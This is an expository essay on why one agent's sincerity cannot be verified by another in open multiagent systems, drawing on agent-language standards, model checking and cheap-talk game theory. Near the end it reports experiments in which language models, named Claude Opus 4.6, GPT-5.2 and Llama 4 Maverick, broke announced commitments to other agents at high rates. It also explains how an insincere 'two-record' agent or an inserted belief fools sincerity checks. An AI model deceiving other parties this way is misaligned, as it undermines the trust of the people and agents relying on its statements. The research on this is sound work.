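# Sincerity between agents in open systems: why it cannot be verified, and what contradictory statements show

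## The claim and the terms it uses

In computer science, an agent is a program that acts on its own behalf and exchanges messages with others. A multiagent system is a group of agents that interact in a shared setting, such as an online market. The system is open when its agents come from different builders, serve different interests and may join or leave. Agents in open systems tell one another what they have, what they know and what they plan to do, so designers of their languages have had to ask how one agent could find out whether another means what it says. Munindar Singh answered in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999) that, in general, an agent cannot safely determine this.

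Suppose a seller's agent tells a buyer's agent it has never dealt with, "I have ten units and intend to ship on Friday." The buyer wants to know whether there are ten units in the warehouse, whether the seller's agent believes there are, whether it intends to ship on Friday, and whether the goods will actually leave that day. What the agent believes or intends can differ from what is true or what happens, and the buyer receives the same message either way. If a clerk forgot to record a sale, the agent may report ten units in good faith when there are nine. An agent whose records show no stock may say "ten" to keep the buyer interested and be right by accident because a delivery has just arrived. A seller can fully intend to ship on Friday and fail because the carrier is on strike. Another seller may have no such intention but ship on Friday anyway because no better offer turned up.

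A statement is sincere if its speaker believes it, and a promise is sincere if its speaker intends to keep it. So a sincere statement can be false. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it; on this definition a lie can turn out true, as with the empty shelf. (For a program, "belief" is shorthand for the information about the world that it holds and acts on.)

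Insincerity includes more than lying. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, describe a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it doesn't. The merchant may have sincerely believed it would, may never have believed it, or may have been unsure and claimed to believe it in order to close the deal. The last case is insincere but not quite a lie. The customer could tell these cases apart only by auditing the merchant's databases, which customers can seldom do outside certain legal disputes.

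### Speech acts and the sincerity condition

Agent languages take their structure from speech act theory, which grew out of the philosopher John Austin's observation that saying something is often doing something. A judge, for example, marries a couple by declaring them married. Austin argued that a speaker could put any communication in this form by adding a verb that names the act. In Chopra and Singh's examples, "the shipment will arrive on Wednesday" becomes "I inform you that the shipment will arrive on Wednesday", "send me the goods" becomes a request, and "I'll pay you $5" becomes a promise. Designers of agent languages made the verb into a message type and the rest into the message's content, so an agent can use the same content to inform another agent that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday or to ask whether it will.

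The seller's sentence contains two acts. "I have ten units" informs the buyer about the stock. Read literally, "I intend to ship on Friday" informs the buyer about the seller's present plans, so it was true when sent even if the seller changes its mind on Thursday. A promise to ship on Friday would be about the shipment itself, and the seller would break it by changing its mind.

A sincerity condition is a rule in a communication language that an agent may assert something only if it believes it. The main agent languages of the 1990s all had one. The earliest, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), came out of a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA. In the draft by Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993), *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, a "tell" message indicates that a sentence is in the sender's "virtual knowledge base", the store of beliefs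 and goals that an agent presents to others, whatever its internal code. The drafters knew that autonomous agents might have conflicting agendas. Even so, when Labrou and Finin defined the message types more exactly in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, they required the sender of a "tell" to believe its content, and they specified that the receiver then *knows* that the sender believes it. Under their rules, an agent can know another's state of mind because a message has communicated it, which is safe only where nobody lies.

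France Télécom's language, Arcol, had a fuller logic behind it. The company submitted it to the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities that was drawing up a standard, and FIPA based its own language on it. In the standard that FIPA (2002) issued, the act by which agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ has this definition:

$$\text{FP: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi) \qquad\qquad \text{RE: } B_j\varphi$$

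FP stands for the feasibility preconditions, which must hold before *i* can perform the act, and RE for the rational effect, the result *i* aims to bring about by performing it. $B_i\varphi$ means that *i* believes φ. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that *j* already believes either φ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So *i* may inform *j* of φ only if *i* believes φ and does not think that *j* already has a view on φ. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget called the first part, $B_i\varphi$, the sincerity condition in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, where they proposed Arcol.

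Statements of intention fall under the same rule. FIPA defines "agree", the message with which an agent accepts a request to do something, as informing the other party that the agent intends to do it. If the buyer had asked for a Friday shipment and the seller had agreed, the seller would formally have stated that it intended to ship on Friday, and the statement would be sincere if the seller believed it had that intention. Sadek and colleagues assume in their logic that agents are never wrong about their own attitudes, so an agent that believes it intends to ship does intend to ship.

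The condition also governs what hearers conclude. In the logic of Sadek and colleagues, an agent that observes a communicative act must come to believe that the act's lasting preconditions hold. A buyer that hears "ten units" must therefore conclude that the seller believes there are ten. FIPA's wording is weaker. The message "entitles" the receiver to believe that the sender believes the content, and whether the receiver also accepts the content depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". These two provisions are hard to reconcile, because if the buyer may take the seller's belief as given, the seller's sincerity is already settled and only its reliability should be left to judge. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledges that an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, and puts such cases beyond the scope of the specification.

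All this was reasonable for the systems these languages grew out of. According to Chopra and Singh, one line of work began with tools that helped a person query a database or book a train ticket, and a person gains nothing by lying to a ticket-booking program. Another connected expert systems whose builders wanted them to share knowledge. France Télécom was demonstrating its technology on a telephone directory of voice services. Its submission included a basic protocol under which an agent must adopt the other party's intentions whenever it recognises them, unless it objects. That suits an information service better than a seller, who would often have to object to a customer's intentions, such as paying half price.

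Arcol requires agents to be sincere and lets them assume that others are, so Singh concluded in 1998 that it cannot be used where sincerity is in doubt, including in electronic commerce and any kind of negotiation. Designers could still use Arcol in a market, but only by disregarding the official meaning of its messages. Something like this seems to have happened with the FIPA standard. In 2011 Chopra and Singh reported that developers used FIPA's rules about the order of messages, but that its formal semantics, the part that refers to beliefs and intentions, "is never used in multiagent systems".

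### What openness takes away

Singh describes the agents in an open system as autonomous and heterogeneous. Autonomy means an agent has few constraints on how it behaves, because its user is independent of the other users. Heterogeneity means its designer has few constraints on how to build it, because the designers are also independent of each other.

An agent is autonomous in this sense if no other agent controls what it does or what messages it sends, which has little to do with intelligence. Chopra and Singh compare a simple bidding program, whose owner gives it a shopping list and maximum prices, with a sophisticated one that reads its owner's correspondence and works out what to buy. Both are autonomous. If the auctioneer controlled the bidders, it could make them bid any amount, so the process would not really be an auction.

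Each property removes a way of securing sincerity. The buyer cannot make the seller's agent speak sincerely, because that agent is autonomous. Because the agents are heterogeneous, the buyer also cannot assume that the seller's agent works as its own does and so would say "ten" only if its records showed ten. That reasoning is sound in a closed system, because a developer who builds all the agents correctly knows the internal state behind each message. Chopra and Singh accept this, but they consider such a system effectively centralised and of very limited use.

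### Three claims in every message

To say what a message means between strangers, Singh turned to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who communicates implicitly makes three "validity claims". The objective claim is that the communication is true. The subjective claim is that it is sincere, meaning that the speaker believes or intends what it communicates. The practical claim is that the speaker is justified in making it. Singh worked out what each amounts to for different types of message, and the seller's case, with the intention turned into a promise, comes out like this:

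| Claim | "I have ten units" | "I promise to ship on Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | There are ten units | The goods will ship on Friday |
| Subjective | The seller believes there are ten | The seller intends to ship on Friday |
| Practical | The seller has reason to know the stock | The seller is able to make the shipment happen |

A speaker makes all three claims even when they are false, and a hearer may challenge any of them. Singh therefore treats them as the speaker's public obligations (social commitments), although one of them concerns the speaker's mind. But some are harder to challenge than others. The buyer can send someone to count the units, and can appeal to whoever runs the market about claims that rest on an institution's rules. To challenge the seller's sincerity, the buyer has to infer the seller's beliefs and intentions from what else the seller says and does.

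The seller's original wording, "I intend to ship on Friday", is harder for the buyer to check. It is about the seller's mind, so the buyer cannot verify it by counting stock in the warehouse. If the seller knows its own intentions, the statement is false exactly when it is insincere, so the buyer cannot check its truth and its sincerity separately.

### The claim itself

Singh writes that a speaker is committed to being sincere, even though the listener may be unable to detect insincerity without some way of inferring what the speaker believes. One such way is through "contradictory statements that I make at about the same time". Singh concludes more generally that agents in open environments "cannot safely determine whether or not another agent is sincere".

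Singh does not explain why the statements must come at about the same time, but the reason is probably that beliefs change. A seller that reports ten units at nine o'clock and none at noon may have sold them. The KQML draft by Finin and colleagues allowed for such changes. Messages were tentative by default, so the sender could take them back, but a sender could also mark a message as permanent, guaranteeing never to deny it. If two contradictory statements come only a minute apart, a sale is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

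The claim depends heavily on the word "safely", which Singh does not define either. Later in the same paper, Singh allows that an observer can verify or falsify a claim about a mental state by eliciting the agent's beliefs, but adds that nobody can do this reliably without "significant assumptions" about the agent's design and behaviour. So the claim is best read as conditional: if an agent can assume little about how another works, it cannot reliably judge the other's sincerity. Singh does not prove this, but argues in support that an agent's program does not fix a unique set of beliefs, even for someone who can read it.

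The claim also covers insincerity, since "whether or not" includes establishing that an agent is insincere as well as establishing that it is sincere. The sentence before the claim names a way in which insincerity might come to light, but the words "in general" keep the two consistent. A listener may sometimes catch an insincere speaker, but it has no method that works in every case.

To verify the seller's sincerity, the buyer would have to use the evidence it has to rule out every insincere explanation of the message. To detect insincerity, it needs evidence that a sincere seller would be unlikely to produce. Finding no such evidence doesn't verify sincerity, because a careful liar also leaves none. The buyer may still have good reason to trust the seller without verifying anything. If the seller has delivered on time for years and the order is small, the chance of a lie may be too low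 to worry about, even though a swindler saving one big fraud for later would have the same record. Singh's claim is about safe determination, so it doesn't rule out this sort of trust, which commerce among people has always relied on.

Logic and game theory help answer how much the claim rules out and how much a listener can learn from a contradiction. They set limits on what anyone could infer from an agent's code, its stated intentions, or contradictions among its own statements and those of other agents. Experiments also help answer these questions. Psychologists have tested whether liars contradict themselves more than honest people do, and researchers have run comparable tests on language models, sometimes with access to the model's internals. Designers of communication protocols have tried to avoid relying on sincerity at all.

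## Theory: why an outside observer cannot test what an agent believes

A buyer that wants to check whether the seller's agent believes there are ten units in stock has two problems. It can't look inside the agent, because the owner doesn't have to show anyone the program and may want to keep it secret from competitors. Even if the owner handed it over, the buyer would still have to decide what in the program counts as a belief about stock.

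Singh raises both problems. Under the first, the seller's agent may still have a definite belief that the buyer can't see. The second is more fundamental, because Singh argues that beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined" for agents built in different ways.

### What would count as believing that it is raining

Singh illustrated the deeper problem with a hypothetical agent, Avi, that sends the message "inform(raining)" to another agent, Bob. Under the sincerity condition, Avi may send this only if it believes that it is raining, so a tester with Avi's code needs to know what in the code would show that belief.

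Suppose Avi's programmer gave it a data structure called "beliefs". Singh had two objections to testing whether Avi believes it is raining by looking for the word "raining" there. First, most working programs have no such structure, so the test would imply that they have no beliefs and that everything they report is insincere. Second, the contents of the structure don't determine how an agent behaves. Two agents could have identical entries but, because of the rest of their code, act so differently that nobody could say for sure they had the same beliefs. For example, one agent might close the windows whenever "raining" appears in the structure, while the other never consults the entry and goes on watering the garden. It would be odd to say the second agent believes it is raining.

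Now suppose Avi has no such structure, only a humidity sensor and a rule that closes the windows when the reading goes above 90. One tester could say that Avi believes it is raining whenever the reading is that high, and another that Avi believes only that the air is damp. Both descriptions fit everything Avi does. People often describe machines in terms of beliefs and goals, but as Singh pointed out, doing so doesn't show how to work out one correct list of a program's beliefs from the program and its surroundings. Avi's other messages raise similar questions. If Avi asks Bob to make it rain, for instance, a tester would have to find out whether Avi believes that Bob can.

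Without an agreed test, the tester must rely on the designer's word. Singh thought this made no sense, because an agent's compliance with the standard would then depend on how somebody had documented the agent. A programmer could make any agent compliant by adding a comment that the program was correct.

Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) give a more practical case in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, where old software is wrapped in an agent so that it can exchange messages with other agents. They argue that nobody can prove such an agent follows the rules for "inform", because there is no precise definition of when the old software believes something.

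Although the Avi example shows that no single test works for every program, a tester who can read the code will still sometimes be able to call an agent insincere. Suppose a seller's agent has only one stock record, which shows zero, and its program sends "ten" to every buyer who asks. On any reasonable definition of belief, the agent doesn't believe there are ten units. The definitions give different answers in less simple cases, such as an agent with two databases that disagree, or one that works from last week's estimate.

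The two arguments also partly conflict. Under the weaker one, the seller's belief is a fact that the buyer can't discover. If the stronger argument is right, there is sometimes no such fact, so whether the seller was sincere has no answer. This second problem is worse for a language standard. Programmers can obey a rule that nobody can check, but they can't tell whether they are obeying it if it has no definite meaning for their program.

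### Conformance testing

Designers of a standard need to know which programs follow it. Given a program and a communication language with a defined semantics, they must decide whether the program respects that semantics whenever it uses the language. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, calls this the conformance testing problem. Checking that an agent's messages have the right form is trivial. To check their meaning, a tester has to show that the sender met the language's conditions for sending them.

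Wooldridge observed that this turns conformance testing into the standard problem of proving that a program meets a specification, since a sincerity condition is in effect a specification. Computer scientists have long had methods for doing this, which work when the terms of the specification refer to something in the program. For example, a tester can check the specification "The variable *x* is never negative" by finding *x* in the code and following what happens to it.

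FIPA's condition for "inform", $B_i\varphi$, looks similar, but its terms refer to nothing in the program. The operator $B_i$ belongs to a logic of belief and intention with its own mathematical models, and there is no general procedure for finding the model that describes a given program. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, call this the problem of computational grounding. They also quote FIPA's admission, in a 1999 version of its specification, that showing an implementation to be correct "is not a problem which has been solved". FIPA left the matter to future work and, according to Wooldridge and colleagues, neither defined compliance testing concretely nor indicated how to do it.

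### Knowledge in place of belief

Wooldridge's solution was to drop belief and use a notion of knowledge that has a definite meaning for any program. At any instant, a program has reached some point in its code, and its variables have certain values. Together these make up the program's local state. The global state of a system consists of the local states of all its agents. Two global states are indistinguishable to agent *i* if *i*'s local state is the same in both, which we can write as $g \sim_i g'$. An agent then knows φ if φ holds in every state that it can't distinguish from the actual one:

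$$g \models K_i\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad g' \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } g' \text{ such that } g \sim_i g'$$

If Avi's humidity reading goes above 90 only when it is raining, then Avi knows that it is raining whenever the reading is that high, because it is raining in every state in which Avi's memory contains such a reading. If the reading sometimes goes above 90 on a humid day without rain, Avi doesn't know. This is true whether or not Avi has a variable called "raining" or a list of beliefs.

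With this definition, the condition on "inform" becomes something that a tester can try to prove about a program:

$$\mathit{do}_i(\mathit{inform}_{i,j}(\varphi)) \Rightarrow K_i\varphi$$

In words, whenever agent *i* informs agent *j* of φ, *i* knows φ. Wooldridge gives similar rules for asking a question, committing to an action and promising to refrain from one.

A short program shows how the test works. It sets a variable *x* to 5, and a conditional jump then skips a line that would have told another agent that *x* isn't 5. Next it promises not to send the message "*x* is greater than 6" until *x* is 7. It adds 1 to *x* until *x* is greater than 6, then sends the message. *x* is now 7, so the program has kept its promise. It also knows that *x* is greater than 6, because a program always knows the values of its own variables. Wooldridge describes the full proof as straightforward but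 rather long. An agent receiving the message would have seen only the promise and the message, and could not have told from them what *x* was.

The proof starts from a formula that describes how the whole system behaves, and a tester needs the programs of all the agents in the system to derive it. A buyer in an open market has only its own program. Even if it obtained the rest, the proof would cover only that set of agents, and new ones may join later.

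Replacing belief with knowledge also makes the test depend on whether a statement is true. The actual state is always among those an agent can't rule out, so anything it knows in this sense is true. An agent therefore breaks Wooldridge's rule whenever it sends false information, even in good faith. The seller whose clerk forgot to record a sale fails the test just as a liar would, although the seller would have met FIPA's condition. The rule for commitments is stricter, since an agent has to know that it will perform the action in time. A program that commits to shipping by Friday doesn't conform if a strike could stop the goods from leaving, however firmly it intends to ship them.

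Passing the test also doesn't make an agent candid. The definition covers whatever follows from the agent's local state, even if the program never uses it. Suppose a seller's agent has accurate records of purchases and sales, which imply that ten units are left. The agent tells every buyer "ten" without ever doing the sum. Its message satisfies the rule as long as the records imply ten, but it would have sent the same message if they had implied four. A seller also satisfies the rule if it correctly reports ten units but doesn't mention that eight of them have water damage. Wooldridge tests whether the sender has the information it passes on, which is useful to know about a data source but isn't the same as sincerity.

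Vieira and colleagues instead kept belief and gave up generality. They worked with AgentSpeak, a programming language in which every agent has a "belief base", an explicit set of facts that changes as the agent perceives its surroundings. Believing something therefore has a precise definition for these agents. Beliefs can also affect what an agent does, because a new belief can trigger one of its plans. This partly answers the worry about the agent that waters the garden in the rain. But they acknowledge that, formally, their results apply only to AgentSpeak agents. In an open system, each designer chooses the programming language.

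### Why the listener never knows

Wooldridge's definition of knowledge is the standard one for distributed systems, in which separate computers work together by exchanging messages. Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* gives a general framework for reasoning about such systems, where a message matters because it changes what their members know. Singh's claim about sincerity follows in a few lines if we apply Wooldridge's definition to the listener instead of the speaker.

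One adjustment is necessary. In Wooldridge's logic, the states that an agent compares all belong to a single run of the system. A listener that wonders whether it is dealing with an honest agent has to consider different runs, including runs with a different program at the other end. So let a "situation" be everything about the system up to some moment, including all the programs and what is in their memories. Two situations are indistinguishable to the listener if everything it has received, observed and worked out is the same in both. Let *S* stand for "the speaker was sincere when it sent this message". The listener *l* knows *S* in situation *w* under this condition:

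$$w \models K_l S \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w' \models S \ \text{ for every possible } w' \text{ such that } w \sim_l w'$$

Now assume that an insincere speaker could have sent any message that a sincere speaker sends, and the listener would have seen exactly the same things. More precisely, for every situation in which the listener has received the message and *S* is true, there is a possible situation that looks the same to the listener but in which *S* is false.

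A listener who has received the message doesn't know *S*, the proposition that the speaker was sincere. If the speaker was sincere, then by assumption the listener can't distinguish the situation from one in which the speaker was insincere, and so doesn't know *S*. If the speaker was insincere, *S* is false, so nobody can know it.

The logic is simple, so the conclusion depends on the assumption, which openness makes plausible. For any seller's program that reports its stock sincerely, another programmer could write an agent that keeps two stock records, one real and one false. This agent runs the sincere program on the false record and sends whatever messages that program would send. If the real record shows zero and the false one shows ten, the buyer receives "ten", exactly as it would from an honest seller with ten in stock.

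Agents in an open system are heterogeneous, so some may be two-record agents, and they are autonomous, so nobody can stop an owner from using one. The buyer doesn't see the code, so it can't tell which of the two programs it is dealing with. If the market's operator wrote all the agents, or inspected each program and ensured that no others ran, the assumption could fail, and the argument would fail with it. KQML came close to building the two-record agent into the language, because its "virtual knowledge base" held only the beliefs that an agent presented to others.

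The buyer can't test what the agent believes by counting the goods. Even if there are ten units, the two-record agent may have been right by accident, because of a delivery nobody had entered yet.

This standard for knowledge isn't too high for a buyer to learn about the stock. Counting ten sealed boxes doesn't rule out that they contain bricks, but the buyer can open them, and each further check of the warehouse rules out some of the ways in which the stock report could be false. Further observation of the seller's messages never rules out the two-record agent, because its programmer designed it to send those same messages.

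The objection is fair as a point about practice, because the derivation doesn't account for how likely each possibility is. In a market where an agent can collect payment for goods it doesn't have, somebody has a reason to write the two-record agent, so the buyer should take that possibility seriously. Among weather stations that share readings for free, it is hard to see why anyone would write one.

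### Why insincerity is easier to establish

A listener that assumes nothing about how a speaker works can't know that the speaker is *insincere* either, because it can't rule out every sincere explanation of what it has seen. Suppose the seller reports ten units in stock and a second later reports none. The seller may consult two databases in turn and believe whichever it read last, in which case both reports were sincere.

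The buyer can rule out this explanation by assuming that the seller's beliefs are consistent and didn't change in that second. Under these assumptions, the seller can't have believed both that there were ten units and that there were none, so it sent at least one message it didn't believe. The buyer then knows that the seller was insincere at least once, but not in which message.

The same assumption does not help verify sincerity. The two-record agent's beliefs are consistent, and so are its messages, because they all come from the record for show. To rule out such an agent, the buyer would have to assume that the seller's messages match its beliefs, which is what the buyer was trying to find out. Assuming that an agent is competent is therefore sometimes enough to expose an insincere speaker, but to confirm that a speaker is sincere, the listener must either assume honesty or have reliable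 information about the program that is running.

### Closed systems, where the test works

If this reasoning is right, it should be possible to check sincerity in a system where one developer has all the programs and the programming language defines what a belief is. Wooldridge and colleagues built such a system around their language MABLE, which resembles C but gives each agent explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. A programmer can add a formal claim about how the agents will behave, and a program called a model checker then checks it against every possible run of the system. If some run violates the claim, the model checker reports that run as a counterexample.

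In their example, each of two agents has three beliefs, chooses one arbitrarily and informs the other agent of it. Agent 1 believes that *a* is 10, *b* is 2 and *c* is 5. The claim is the sincerity condition for one of its messages:

$$\text{always: } \big(\text{agent 1 is about to inform agent 2 that } a = 10\big) \rightarrow B_1(a = 10)$$

The model checker confirmed the claim. Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the line that gave agent 1 its belief about *a* and let it send "inform" messages whatever it believed. This time the claim failed, because in some runs agent 1 told agent 2 something it didn't believe. The model checker could test both versions because "Agent 1 believes that *a* is 10" means that this fact is in agent 1's store of beliefs, which the model checker can read.

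MABLE also lets a developer enforce sincerity instead of checking for it. The rules for each type of message sit in a separate file, where the developer can specify that an agent may send an "inform" only when it believes the content. An agent that tries to send an "inform" it doesn't believe has to wait until it does, possibly forever. The developer can therefore prevent lying without changing the agents' programs. Wooldridge and colleagues expected most applications to use the other setting, in which an agent can always send its message.

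They varied the receiving agents in the same way. A "credulous" agent comes to believe whatever another agent tells it. A "sceptical" one concludes only that the sender intends it to believe the message. They used the model checker to confirm that credulous agents always end up believing what they hear, while whether sceptical agents do depends on the rest of their program.

Because MABLE uses belief, it allows an agent to be sincere but wrong, which avoids one of the drawbacks of Wooldridge's earlier approach. Nothing in the example program sets *a* to 10. Agent 1 believes *a* is 10 only because a line of code inserted that belief, and the sincerity claim still holds.

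The same feature makes the test easy to cheat. A programmer who wants agent 1 to report a falsehood can insert the matching belief just before the agent sends the message, and the model checker will classify the agent as sincere. The programmer is then much like Singh's, who declares the program correct in a comment, although here the declaration has a precise meaning that the rest of the program can use. This hardly matters in a closed system, where developers test their own agents and have no reason to fool themselves, but a seller who has to satisfy a suspicious buyer has a reason to cheat.

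MABLE is also hard to use in an open system because its model checker can handle only systems with a finite number of states and no input from outside while they run. If the agents are to deal with an outside party, the developer has to model that party as another agent and decide in advance everything it might do. The number of states also grows quickly, especially when agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Wooldridge and colleagues tried a second example of about 250 lines, in which a manager offers a task to two bidders. Checking each of two properties took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor.

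*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) later made such checks more widely available. It describes a system for verifying programs in languages built around beliefs, desires and intentions, with a layer that translates the programs' semantics into a form a model checker can use. A developer therefore no longer needs a purpose-built language like MABLE, but still needs one that defines what a belief is. A neural network contains no such definition, so researchers have tried to read a language model's beliefs from its internal activity.

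A seller could try to use a result of this kind in an open market by publishing its program and the proof that the program is sincere. The buyer could rerun the model checker to confirm the proof, but would still need assurance that the published program is the one answering its messages, and that the beliefs declared in the program come from the records the seller uses to run its business.

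## Theory: when a stated intention carries no information

A buyer that can't see inside the seller's agent may still know what the seller wants. It can then consider what such a seller would say with ten units in stock and with none. If the seller would say "ten" in both cases, hearing "ten" gives the buyer no reason to change its mind about the stock.

Economists study this problem as cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. Its first example is a firm that wants to hire Sally for the more demanding of two jobs if she is able and for the other if she isn't, but doesn't know her ability. Suppose Sally would enjoy the demanding job and be bored in the other if she is able, but would find the demanding job too stressful if she isn't. She has no reason to lie, because fooling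 the firm would put her in the wrong job. Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability even if she lacks it, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

When the better-paid job is on offer, a less able Sally says what an able Sally would truthfully say, because those words get her the job. The two-record agent showed that an insincere seller can always copy a sincere one, but copying doesn't always serve its interests. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and argue that some sellers ask a round price to signal that they would accept less for a quick sale. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A patient seller has little reason to imitate an impatient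 one, since doing so would only attract lower offers. Buyers can therefore learn something from a round price even though setting one is free.

Cheap talk can also fail when nobody has a reason to lie. If the firm ignores everything Sally says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, the firm is right to ignore her. In this situation, called a babbling equilibrium, each party is doing the best it can given what the other does. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

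### Aumann's example

"I intend to ship on Friday" is about what the speaker will do, which complicates matters, because the speaker's best action may depend on whether the listener believes it. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the standard example in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Two hunters each decide whether to cooperate in hunting a stag or to defect and catch rabbits. Each cell gives the payoff of the player choosing the row, then that of the other player:

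| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Defect** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating, which yields 9 instead of 8, and one who expects the other to defect does best by defecting, which yields 7 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Both players prefer the first, but cooperating is risky. If the other player cooperates with probability $x$, cooperating yields $9x$ on average and defecting yields $8x + 7(1-x) = 7 + x$. Cooperating is better only if $x$ is above 7/8.

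Suppose one player can say "I will cooperate" before they choose. That player wants the other to believe it whether or not it is true, because a cooperator gets 9 if the other cooperates and 0 if not, while a defector gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not. The player would therefore say it in either case. Aumann concluded that even an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

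We can put this as a calculation. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone speaks, that the speaker means to cooperate. Assume that a speaker who means to cooperate always says so, and that one who means to defect says "I will cooperate" with probability $q$. After hearing the message, the listener should put the probability that the speaker means to cooperate at

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

In Aumann's argument, $q$ is 1, so the result is $p$, the probability the listener started with. If some defectors kept quiet or admitted their plans, $q$ would be lower and the message would carry some information.

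Farrell and Rabin separate two properties that make a stated intention credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They apply these tests to several games, including two friends choosing where to eat and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does:

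| Message | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to Eatery 2", to a friend who wants to eat together | Yes | Yes |
| "I will cooperate", in Aumann's game | Yes | No |
| "I will cooperate", in the prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

A seller that takes payment in advance and never expects to meet the buyer again is in the bottom row when it says it will ship. It wants the buyer to believe this whether or not it intends to ship, and once it has the money, it gains nothing by shipping.

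Theorists disagree about the middle row. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. The disagreement is about when the speaker decides what to do. Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker has already decided to defect and is only choosing what to say. But a speaker who hasn't decided yet, and who expects the listener to believe "I will cooperate", should cooperate, because 9 is more than 8. Farrell had made this point in 1988, and it gave experimenters a prediction to test.

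### How people and language models respond

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play three versions of the game for money, one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. The players were anonymous and changed partners at random over ten rounds. In each pair, one player completed the sentence "I intend to play" on a slip with a letter for cooperating or defecting. The other player saw the slip, and then both chose.

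Senders announced cooperation on 315 of the 330 slips. They kept their word in 296 of those cases, and the receivers cooperated in 297. Overall, players cooperated 91% of the time, compared with 35% in sessions without slips. The receivers were right to believe the slips, although according to Aumann's argument the slips should have made no difference.

Charness then changed the order, so that senders committed to an action before filling in the slip, and receivers knew this. Cooperation fell to 47%. Of the 180 senders, 95 chose to defect, and 63 of those announced cooperation anyway, so $q$ in the calculation above was about two thirds. The other 32 admitted that they were defecting, which could only hurt them. A slip announcing cooperation was accurate 57% of the time, compared with a cooperation rate of 47% among all senders, so it carried a little information. That was not nearly enough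 to act on, because in this version cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than six times in seven. The six groups also differed greatly, with two cooperating almost always and two soon hardly at all. The slip's wording had changed too, to "I indicate that my play is", so the order of events may not explain the whole drop.

A dislike of breaking written promises probably does not explain the students' behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders announced that they would cooperate, but only 7 of those 71 did. Hardly any receivers were deceived.

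Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, got results closer to Aumann's prediction when both players sent messages. According to Charness, their players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. When both had announced cooperation, they followed through in only half of cases. The figure was 96% in a similar game where a defector earns the same whatever the other player does, and so has no reason to mislead. Charness tried Clark and colleagues' payoffs in Barcelona with one-way slips, and both players cooperated in 101 of 120 pairs. The payoffs alone therefore don't explain the lower cooperation in Clark and colleagues' experiment, which may come from the two-way messages or from the participants. "No information" is too strong a claim about people, but the reliability of such messages varies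 a great deal between similar experiments.

Language models have played these games as well. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small models exchange one-sentence messages before each of ten rounds. In their stag hunt, as in Aumann's, a defector gains if the other player cooperates. Messages raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in all four games tested, including the prisoner's dilemma. Charness's students treated the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma very differently, so these models were probably not weighing each other's incentives as the students did. Without messages, two of the models switched actions almost every round, even in a game where one action always gives a higher payoff, so part of the improvement may just be steadier play.

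*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested larger models in groups of five. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. No model was consistently reliable or unreliable across games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, but it did so 62% of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer to give up some reward for the group. GPT-5.2 broke its word between 15% and 97% of the time, depending on the game. An agent's record of keeping promises in one kind of interaction is therefore poor evidence of whether it will keep them in another.

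In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their word 98% of the time by announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which was better for the group. An insincere message can still be informative. If an agent always did the opposite of what it announced, a listener who knew this could predict its actions perfectly. A message carries no information when the speaker would send it whatever it meant to do.

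### How much a biased speaker can say

In the hiring example, Sally's interests either match the firm's or leave her with nothing credible to say. Most advisers' interests partly match those of the people they advise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a speaker can communicate, and an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture covers the simplest case.

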